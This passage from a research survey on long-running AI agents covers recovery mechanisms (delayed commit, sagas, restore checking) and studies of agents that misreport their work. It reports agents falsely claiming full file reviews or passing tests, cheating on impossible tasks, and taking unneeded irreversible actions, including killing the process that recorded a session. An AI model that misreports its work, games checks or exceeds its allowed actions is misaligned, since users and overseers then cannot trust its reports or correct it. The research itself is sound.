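Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails after the team adapted them to the email tool, so the benefit comes from holding the email back and isn't unique to Atomix. On customer-service tasks with a 30% fault rate, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, only one more than replay from a checkpoint.

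Cordon also holds back external effects and checks the whole task before releasing them. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message could reveal information derived from the secret. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it became final, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary work. In a separate test, Cordon rolled back local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent was able to resume its work in all 15 checks.

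Delayed commit works only if the effect can wait and something detects the problem before the commit point. The database request can't wait, because the agent needs the address for its next step. A stage with several held effects can also end half-finished. For example, the harness may send a payment and then repeatedly fail to send the email that should follow it. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the outside services could prevent this, by supporting a shared commit procedure. Atomix records which effects went out and which failed.

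### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga pattern for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car, the harness cancels the hotel and then the flight. It cancels them in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

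The harness must know exactly which steps took effect, and each of them must have a compensating action that works. Nothing can unsend an email, though a correction may help. Even successful compensation can leave some effects in place, such as a cancellation fee. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after a refund, because the customer was still charged twice.

In the database example, the harness could use the identifier in its log to delete "search-test" during the rollback. If the deletion fails, the database keeps running and costing money. The harness can try again, since repeating the deletion of that exact database does no further harm. If the deletion keeps failing, a person has to step in. Atomix marks such effects as unresolved and reports them to the operator.

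Letting the agent work out what to clean up is riskier. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run. A similar mistake at the cloud provider could delete somebody else's database.

### Refusing an unsafe restore

Some restores leave the agent with no safe way to continue. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that identifies these restores. The algorithm also covers saving a checkpoint, forking a run into alternatives and merging branches.

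The paper's main example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The school gives one approval, allows payment to only one supplier, and permits shipment only after payment. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains the approval and authorises payment to supplier R. It then asks to restore the checkpoint so it can consider supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might request another approval or pay both suppliers.

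The harness therefore relies on a record that the agent cannot alter. This record contains the possible calls and required results, which calls refer to the same action, what the harness has already authorised, and which rules are in force. Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that a checker without any one of these four parts will sometimes give the wrong answer. The check has four steps:

1. Work out what the task would look like after the restore, and list every order of calls that could complete it. A repeated call for the same approval reuses the earlier one.
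2. Remove every order that would break a rule, taking past actions into account.
3. Remove every order that could leave a required result with no permitted way to finish. Repeat this until there is nothing more to remove.
4. If no order remains, refuse the restore and return a proof that no safe continuation exists. Otherwise, allow the agent to follow only the remaining orders.

In the laptop example, step 2 removes every order that includes a payment to L, because the payment to R still counts. If the restored task must keep L available, no safe continuation remains, so the harness refuses.

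Step 3 is necessary because two plans that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose a software release must support a normal plan, which requires approval before deployment, and an emergency plan, which requires deployment before a report. If the agent deploys first, the normal plan can finish only by getting approval after deployment, which the rules forbid. The checker therefore removes the emergency sequence. The emergency plan can then no longer finish, so the checker also removes the normal sequence and rejects the combined task.

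The team proved the core of the checker correct in the proof-checking language Lean, and the checker passed all 19 of its tests. It took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds on accepted cases with 2 to 128 possible results, and at most 5.51 milliseconds on rejections. Checking time can rise steeply when calls may happen in any order, because six calls have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

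The guarantee holds however badly the agent behaves, but it requires every tool call to pass through the harness. Somebody must also define the possible calls in advance and identify which ones count as the same action. If the database request were a single registered action, a restored agent would get the original result back, and the harness would reject a request that didn't match the registered one. Defining the calls in advance is feasible for a purchase with a few fixed steps, but harder for a coding agent that decides what to do as it goes. The tests covered the checker itself, so they don't show how often it would refuse a restore that a coding agent needed. After a refusal, the agent must repair the damaged workspace without restoring an earlier state.

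## Agents that report unverified work as done

Retries, rollbacks and repairs start only after someone learns that the work is wrong. People who delegate a long task usually learn how it went from the agent's final message, and many read little else. Several 2026 studies compare these messages with what the agents did.

### Wrong, unverified and overclaimed work

Suppose the agent in the search example finishes by writing that empty searches no longer crash and that all tests pass.

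The work is wrong if it doesn't meet the requirement. The shortcut that hid lost database connections was wrong, even though every test may have passed and the agent may have accurately reported the results.

Work is unverified if nobody has checked what the agent says about it. For example, an agent may edit the right line and report that empty searches no longer crash, but never run the program. The fix may well work, but the agent has no evidence that it does.

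An overclaim is a completion claim that the agent's own trajectory contradicts. If the last test run printed "2 failed, 14 passed", or if the agent never ran the tests, then "all tests pass" is an overclaim, even if the patch turns out to be correct.

In some settings, agents produce wrong work much more often than they overclaim. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents from written requirements. The 50 builds averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on cases hidden from the builders, yet just 6 of 42 final reports claimed something that the builder's own records contradicted. In eleven runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 on the example cases its builder could see. Those builders had some reason to report success, but they were wrong, since their agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

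A reader can find an overclaim without knowing the right answer, because comparing the message with the trajectory is enough.

### OverclaimBench

File reviews are convenient for detecting overclaims because the trajectory shows which files an agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built the OverclaimBench benchmark from five file-review scenarios. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two involve vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs and turning 519 planning documents into a brief for a software team.

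Each scenario contains one to four planted defects, such as stored card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The material fits in the context window of all eight proprietary models in the study, so lack of space doesn't explain an unread file. The prompts included a request to explain how the agent had decided what to review, and no pressure to hide anything.

Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

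A program measured coverage from the tool calls. It counted a file as touched if a tool's output contained at least one line found only in that file, whether the main agent or a subagent had opened it. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review's final report with the list of untouched files and recorded whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. When the team repeated this step eight times, 91% of the reviews got the same verdict every time.

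Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose that they had skipped files. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader.

Claude Sonnet 5 once opened only one of 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, read 74 proofs line by line and reported 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

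| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: false claim of full coverage | Of these: gap not disclosed | Of these: misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
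| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The ranking depends on whether failing to mention skipped files counts against a model. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the files it had skipped, so it would come first by a wide margin if only false claims counted. Gemini's row isn't comparable with the others because it covers only the two text scenarios, which have the most material.

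Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files, reported that it had read the full source, and found none of the four defects.

The misses probably came mostly from unread material, not from the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their context and 1.8% when they had not, though the comparison also pools scenarios of unequal difficulty. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8% of the defects, but their readers knew that somebody still had to look.

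### What the coverage measure can show

A file counts as touched if the agent saw even one line of it, so an untouched file is strong evidence that the agent didn't read it, but a touched file is only weak evidence that it did. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol counts as complete because it touched all 240 proof files, but it saw 57% of the text and reported that it had read all 240. Only 19.3% of all runs read everything, so the 67.9% figure understates how often agents skipped material.

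A targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large repository, so skipping a file isn't necessarily a mistake. The measure also can't show whether the model used a line that appeared in its context, or why a report was false.

Even an agent that reads a file may not check it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that did not. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of reading what was there.

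The rates don't describe ordinary coding tasks. The team chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and five scenarios are a small sample of what agents do.

A second experiment with six of the models required subagents in half of its 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the rest. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Smyth and colleagues stress that delegation didn't make the remaining incomplete reviews more honest, since the share of these that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so a user would see fewer misleading reviews overall, in about 31% of runs instead of 46%.

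### Reports in real coding sessions

Developers also run into this problem outside the laboratory. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had made their logs public. They used a language model to find episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 after a second check. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its work. Only breaking the developer's instructions (38.33%) and misreading the developer's intentions (26.95%) were more common. An episode could involve more than one problem.

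In one session, a developer asked an agent to go through "task 211" again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it.

Agents seldom corrected themselves unprompted. Only 1,504 of the episodes had a visible resolution. The agent corrected itself in 3% of those, and in 91% it acted after the developer pushed back.

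Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer noticed it and objected in the chat. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled reports whether or not anyone had complained. It compared the claims in 435 work reports, each from a different session, with the trajectory up to that point. It found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

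A claim is unfaithful in this sense if the evidence contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the evidence supports. The definition therefore covers unverified claims as well as overclaims. Some of the errors were minor, such as a miscount that left the rest of the report usable.

Yang and colleagues categorized 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. A few fall into more than one category.

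| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reports "All clean" from a line that shows only that a code checker ran |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presents an untested guess about silent audio as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a fix as live and healthy, but the health check covered an older version |

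In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. After the user objected, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment. Every block did, so the routine never created a table.

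The agent had made the edit it described, but it treated the edit as proof of the effect. Starting the server once would have shown that the edit had not worked. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims of this type. In another case, an agent tested a plugin against a simulated client, saw the plugin start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would no longer hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

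Dealing with such a report took an average of 4.3 further user turns, with a median of 3. Recorded agent time averaged 12.7 minutes, but the median was 5.6, so a few long cases raise the average. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

The two studies aren't independent. Yang and colleagues drew the admitted cases from Tang and colleagues' labels and took their 435 reports from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. Developers who publish their logs are also mostly early adopters. The taxonomy covers only claims that a user noticed and an agent conceded, so the mix could be different among errors that nobody caught.

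### One developer's incident log

Christopher Meiklejohn builds a social app for live music, mostly with a coding agent, and keeps a database of the agent's notable failures. In *Babysitting the Agent* (2026), he reports 22 incidents in one week of spring 2026 and 34 in the next. In 11 of the 22 and 16 of the 34, the agent had claimed something worked and he found that it didn't.

He added 52 guardrails during the same two weeks, each after a specific incident. One blocks the agent from uploading code unless the browser tests have run since the latest commit. He wrote it after the agent reported that the tests had passed, although the only recent run was from a different branch. By his account, each guardrail stops the failure it was written for, and then the agent fails in a new way.

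For example, the agent declared a redesign of the app's festival pages finished before anyone had used the page. The code compiled, 543 tests passed and none failed, and the screenshots looked fine. But when Meiklejohn opened the live site, a black rectangle filled the top of the page and tapping the cards did nothing. He needed five more pull requests to get what the first was supposed to deliver.

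This is one developer's record of one project, and he decides what counts as an incident. The log doesn't show how much work the agent did each week, so the rise from 22 to 34 may simply reflect more activity. It also doesn't show how many incidents there would have been without the guardrails.

### Why the rates differ so much

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted how often agents failed customer-service benchmark tasks but told the customer the job was done. This happened in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks.

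| Evidence | Share with a false or misleading report | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | 80.4% | 774 incomplete reviews |
| One developer's log | 48% | 56 incidents |
| Work reports from real sessions | 37% | 435 reports |
| Customer-service tasks | 36% | 1,730 failed runs |
| Developers' objections | 23% | 16,118 episodes |
| Agents built to order | 14% | 42 final reports |

Most of these figures cover only failed work, so they don't show how likely a "done" is to be false. Advani's data allow a rough estimate. On the airline tasks, agents succeeded 1,404 times and falsely claimed success about 177 times. If they also claimed success after every successful run, about 11% of their claims were false, even though they claimed success after nearly half of their failures.

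The studies also apply different standards. The lowest rate in the table counts only claims that the agent's own records contradict, while OverclaimBench also counts silence. In AgentSWE, no report that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. However, some of the agents that the builders modified also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, that agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted.

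### Why agents overclaim

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that training may reward work that merely looks finished, and calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking". In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing account of it, both earn a high score. Greenblatt suspects this happens mainly on tasks that a program can't grade.

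His evidence comes from his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program switch between tasks while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. In its summary, the agent described this as a way to keep the old versions available. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

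He often got an honest answer when he asked directly like this. The model evidently had the information to write an accurate report, which fits his explanation better than a lack of ability does. But he gives agents unusually long and difficult tasks, and he expects the problem to be rarer in ordinary use. He also noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window ran out, so part of the behaviour may be a learned habit of finishing early.

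Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave the same diagnosis for its model o3, attributing the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Honesty learned on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

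Training could lead agents to report unverified work as done even if the graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Another explanation is that agents get far more feedback about their code than about whether it serves its purpose. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do business tasks by writing code for Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. A misspelled field name caused an immediate error, but a bad business decision usually caused none. In one task that allowed orders only from American suppliers, the agent's code picked suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in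 their names, ignored their addresses, and ran without an error. Ivanov and colleagues say the agents almost always reported success, but don't give a count. They argue that training on code teaches models to treat code that runs as a finished task.

This explanation fits the database tables and the festival pages well, since every signal the agent received there was good. It may also explain the low rate on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, though Advani cautions that other differences between the domains could be responsible. The explanation doesn't fit most of OverclaimBench, because an agent that has opened one of 240 files already has the evidence that it skipped the rest.

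Some false reports seem to be a response to a run that has already failed, since Zhao and colleagues found that most fabrication began at or after lock-in. Similarly, in an experiment by Guo and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, agents concealed the obstacle and reported success when broken tools or missing files made a task impossible.

But every review in OverclaimBench could be completed, and an agent that had missed a few files could have opened them. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. So agents can overclaim without being stuck. Of the three explanations, only training that rewards apparent success applies whether or not the agent was stuck, and it is the hardest to test from outside the companies that train the models.

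### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the problem in their system cards, their published reports on a model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a measure of false completion claims, and that the Opus 5 card warns that the model may pass on subagents' claims without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. METR, which evaluates AI models, also reported in 2026 that models overclaim, and it found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

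Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a wide margin. Greenblatt, who had not used it, guessed from its system card that it was only somewhat better, partly because it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. In his own work, Opus 4.6 left large tasks unfinished less often than Opus 4.5 but cheated more, possibly because he had started giving it harder tasks.

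Stronger models produce fewer misleading reviews on OverclaimBench, mainly because they finish more of their reviews. Across all runs, 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's reviews were misleading, compared with 40% for Fable 5 and 36% for Opus 5. The figures were 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56% for Sol. When a review was incomplete, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that the more capable models in either family reported it more honestly. The benchmark does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2.

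It is unclear whether false reports are becoming more common in real sessions. Tang and colleagues found that developers had to correct agents less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the remaining problems. Because corrections became rarer overall, the growing share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. The growth is also not statistically significant within editor sessions or within command-line sessions. Some of it may come from the shift toward command-line agents, for which the share is higher (26.7% versus 20.4% in editor sessions).

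In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year in work like his. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

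## Why the mechanisms depend on knowing whether the work is right

Meiklejohn could have undone the broken redesign of his festival pages at any time, but he had no reason to until he used the live site and found the faults. He then spent an hour describing them to the agent in five messages, each sent just after the agent had reported the previous fix as complete. Eventually he reverted the redesign and had the agent build it again.

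### The argument in steps

Retries, rollbacks and drift alarms all respond to signals: an error message, odd behaviour such as a loop, a rejection by an acceptance check, or an admission in the agent's own report. If an agent produces wrong work without causing an error, behaves normally and reports that it has finished, only an acceptance check can reveal the mistake. That check can be a test suite, a reviewer or a user who tries the result. Without one, nothing triggers a retry or rollback, however well the harness can do both.

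A short calculation shows the limit this puts on recovery. Let w be the share of tasks on which the agent's work is wrong, s the share of that wrong work that produces a signal, and r the share of signaled mistakes that recovery corrects. Recovery then rescues

w × s × r

of all tasks. If w is 40% and both s and r are 50%, it rescues 10%. Perfect recovery (r = 1) would rescue 20%, but another 20% of tasks would still end in wrong work that nobody had noticed. Reducing that share takes either a better signal or an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

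The recovery block, a fault-tolerant software technique from the 1970s, combines a retry and a rollback with a test of whether the result is right. For example, a program that needs a square root runs a fast method, squares the answer and compares the result with the original number. If they don't match, it restores its earlier state and tries a slower method. Hecht (1979), in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, called this acceptance test a critical feature of the recovery block. Randell and Lee (1978) covered error detection before damage assessment and recovery in their survey of reliable computing.

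Squaring a number is a quick and nearly complete check. Most requests to a coding agent have no comparable check. For example, a program can't verify the result of "redesign the festival pages" with one line of arithmetic.

### Where the signals come from

Even an error message often exists only because somebody wrote a check. *SilentProbe* (2026) sent altered values to commercial web services that agents use as tools. None of 111 altered requests failed silently when a program could check the rule for the value, such as a fixed list of options, but 44 of 61 did when the rule existed only in prose. An automatic gateway in front of the services listed the legal values in all 113 of its rejections, while the services' own 14 rejections read only "Invalid input".

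Agents usually notice explicit errors but often miss wrong values that look plausible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks with simulated tools and made one tool call go wrong in most of the runs. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% of runs where it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so the true detection rate for wrong values is probably below 58.8%.

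Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, and it made no measurable difference. The models in the study are small or fairly old, and current ones may do better. But telling a model to check results doesn't give it a correct value to compare them with.

Behaviour is a less reliable signal than an error message. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, gives detectors recorded runs without their outcomes. It scores how well they rank failed runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the complete record, the best detector scored 0.850 on coding runs but only 0.665 on customer-service runs. These scores may overstate detectors' ability to spot failures, because a detector can gain points by recognising hard tasks.

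The agent's own report is often no help either, since agents frequently describe failed work as finished.

A harness that runs its recovery step every time, instead of relying on a signal, can ruin runs that were going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, had the model Qwen3-14B do household tasks in a text game. At a chosen point, the harness showed the agent either the correct observation or one from two actions earlier. The researchers then continued each run twice from the same state, once normally and once after making the agent look at its surroundings again.

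Across 106 tasks, looking again after an outdated observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Looking again after a correct observation turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. The pattern was weaker in a second set of 100 tasks, and the net effect was not clearly different from zero in either set.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy to estimate whether something was wrong and whether looking again would help. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the policy never intervened after a correct observation and raised overall success from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simpler policy that estimated only whether something was wrong raised it by 2 points with about the same number of interventions. In this experiment, most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing an error was present.

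### Later in time or dependent on information

A sandbox, an in-run drift monitor and most retries act while the agent is still working, so the claim that the four mechanisms are "downstream" of unverified work is mostly false if it means that they act after the agent hands the work over. False reports also tend to come late. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, fabrication usually began only once the run was beyond recovery, so it can't have caused most of those failures.

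"Downstream" could also mean that the mechanisms need information only verification can supply, as many recovery systems do. The rollback method in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), for example, starts from a known failure. It estimates a range of steps likely to contain the decisive error, returns to the first step in that range, and restarts the agent with information about what went wrong.

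*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a design that queues a proposed rollback for human review after a high-risk verification failure or the discovery of weak evidence behind a completion claim. In AgentRewind, by Zhuang and colleagues, the agent itself chooses the checkpoint, based partly on feedback from the environment.

But some rollbacks don't require judging finished work. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a reviewer model watches the run and calls for a rollback when the agent cycles through the same states, repeatedly contradicts established facts about its environment, or follows a plan whose earlier decisions block further progress. If an action fails only because the agent skipped a preparatory step, the reviewer lets the agent continue and do that step. Such a reviewer could help an agent that is visibly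 stuck, but it would have more trouble with the case of GPT-5's website in the wrong folder, because the agent met no obstacle for 16 steps.

### The study of 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs, from where each error entered to the final failure. Most runs came from two systems in which a team of agents answers research questions. Claude read each trajectory in full and recorded whether anything contradicted the error, whether anyone noticed, how the agents responded and which controls could have reached it.

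In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. These two groups make up 88% of the 68. In one of the 19, an agent verifying a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

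In most of these runs, the information needed to reject the work already existed, but nobody read it and acted on it.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and some response followed in 34. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents planned a different next action but kept relying on the same false assumption, so the loop recurred in another form.

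That result makes recovery look hopeless largely because of how the runs were chosen. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and in each one they traced an error whose effects lasted until the end. If an agent had noticed and fully corrected that error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The agents did repair some other errors before a different one made the run fail. Successful runs often include a full recovery, as the terminal runs showed.

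Still, noticing a problem doesn't guarantee recovery. In Kraishan's experiment, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they missed it. These figures combine different kinds of fault, and within each kind, agents that noticed the fault recovered more often. But part of that advantage came from differences between models, and the rest could be chance.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which controls might have helped. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

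Yet they identified only one run in which checkpointing could have both observed and reached the error. The gap between 35 and 1 probably exists because a checkpoint preserves an earlier state but doesn't detect whether the current state is wrong. This is good evidence that the mechanisms depend on knowing whether the work is right, because a restore would have worked in most of those 35 runs if something had triggered it.

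An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have reached 70 runs (74%). A task contract, which sets requirements and limits before work begins, would have reached 64. A judge can only detect an error, and something else still has to repair it, so these figures don't show that a judge is twice as useful as a rollback.

Real judges would probably also catch fewer errors than this ideal one. Shen and colleagues asked several models to find the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs and 10 successful ones. The GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in nearly every failed run, but also in 8 of the 10 successful ones. One human annotator flagged none of those 10, and another flagged one. GPT-5.5 was more lenient and reported no mistake in 11 of the 47 failed runs.

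The study provides only indirect evidence about coding agents. Most of its tasks involved answering questions, and executable tests would have covered the error in only 20 runs, though the proportion could well be higher for code. Almost no run touched a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how often external effects would have made recovery impossible.

The labels are also uncertain, because a model assigned them and Wang and colleagues report no agreement rate with human annotators on the same questions. In 59% of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the point that humans labeled decisive. Nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place, so the figures of 74% and 35 runs are judgements about what would have happened.

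### Failures that need no verdict on the work

Sandboxing is the clearest exception, because it can prevent damage without anyone knowing whether the work is right. In the incident with the Windows junctions, read-only access to the live files would have stopped the deletion whether the agent's repairs were right or wrong. Somebody has to decide beforehand which files are off limits, but they can do that without judging the finished code.

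Crashes and loops are another exception because a harness can detect them without knowing whether the rest of the work is right. It can then stop the loop or resend a request that timed out. AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*, an article from an industry foundation for AI agents, reports that endless loops and timeouts accounted for nearly a third of the failures in an Amazon audit of more than 6,000 failed trajectories. Better retries could therefore prevent a substantial share of failures.

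A badly designed harness can hide a crash, though. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 failed runs from one multi-agent system and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those runs, the harness then replaced the error with an unsupported final answer that no agent had written but that looked like finished work.

Destructive acts raise a different objection, because an agent can do irreversible harm and still report its work accurately. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Some of these runs passed their tests, including one in which the agent killed the process recording its session.

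Such a run would pass an acceptance check that covers only the requested result. In the notation for task specifications, the goal G holds in the final state, but the agent broke one of the invariants I along the way. A reviewer who read the whole trajectory might notice the violation, but a simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Even a perfect review at the end can't restore a file whose only copy is gone, so prevention matters more here than verification.

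### Beliefs that go unchecked during the run

Verification at the end can also come too late for an ordinary mistake. Many failed runs start from a false premise, and by the time the agent reports that it is done, it may have built everything on that premise. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a first mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in about one run in seven.

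A final check is still useful in such a run because it can stop the user from accepting the work and prompt the harness to retry or roll back. But it doesn't recover the time the agent has spent or take back any emails or payments it has sent. An early check can take much less work, and for GPT-5's website it would have taken one command.

The original claim therefore seems too narrow, because it places the basic problem at the handover, when an agent presents unverified work. Many failures begin earlier, when the agent adopts an unverified belief, and a false report may or may not follow. An accurate final report wouldn't have put GPT-5's website in the right folder, but the developer would have learned from it that the agent had not yet committed the site, and could have acted on that.

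### Which failures each mechanism can reach

The table compares the eight classes of failure with the four mechanisms. The second column gives the signal that a mechanism must receive before it can respond.

| Failure | Signal needed | Drift detection | Sandbox | Retry | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | Crash, timeout or error code | Adds little | No help | Works if the fault is temporary | Can restore the state after a crash |
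| Loop or stall | Repetition or lack of progress | Works well on loops | No help | A restart can help | Can return to before the loop |
| Damage outside the task | None to block it; discovery of the loss to repair it | Rarely helps | Blocks it if the target is off limits | No help | Works only if a surviving checkpoint covers the loss |
| Corrupted workspace | A failed test or a comparison with earlier work | Catches some repeated edits | No help | A restart also discards good work | Works well if the harness can identify a good version |
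| False belief | A check of the belief against the environment | Misses most cases | Blocks only actions that cross the boundary | May repeat the belief | Works from before the belief, with a note about it |
| Neglected requirement | A comparison with the request | Catches some if the monitor has the requirements | No help | Can work after a check reveals the omission | Can work after a check reveals the omission |
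| Wrong work reported as done | Rejection by an acceptance check | No help if the run looks normal | No help | Works only after a rejection | Works only after a rejection |
| Decline between versions | Graded runs of the same tasks | Works over many runs | No help | No help | No help |

Sandboxing is an exception, because a sandbox can block a forbidden action without any check on whether the work is right. But it does nothing about wrong work inside its boundary.

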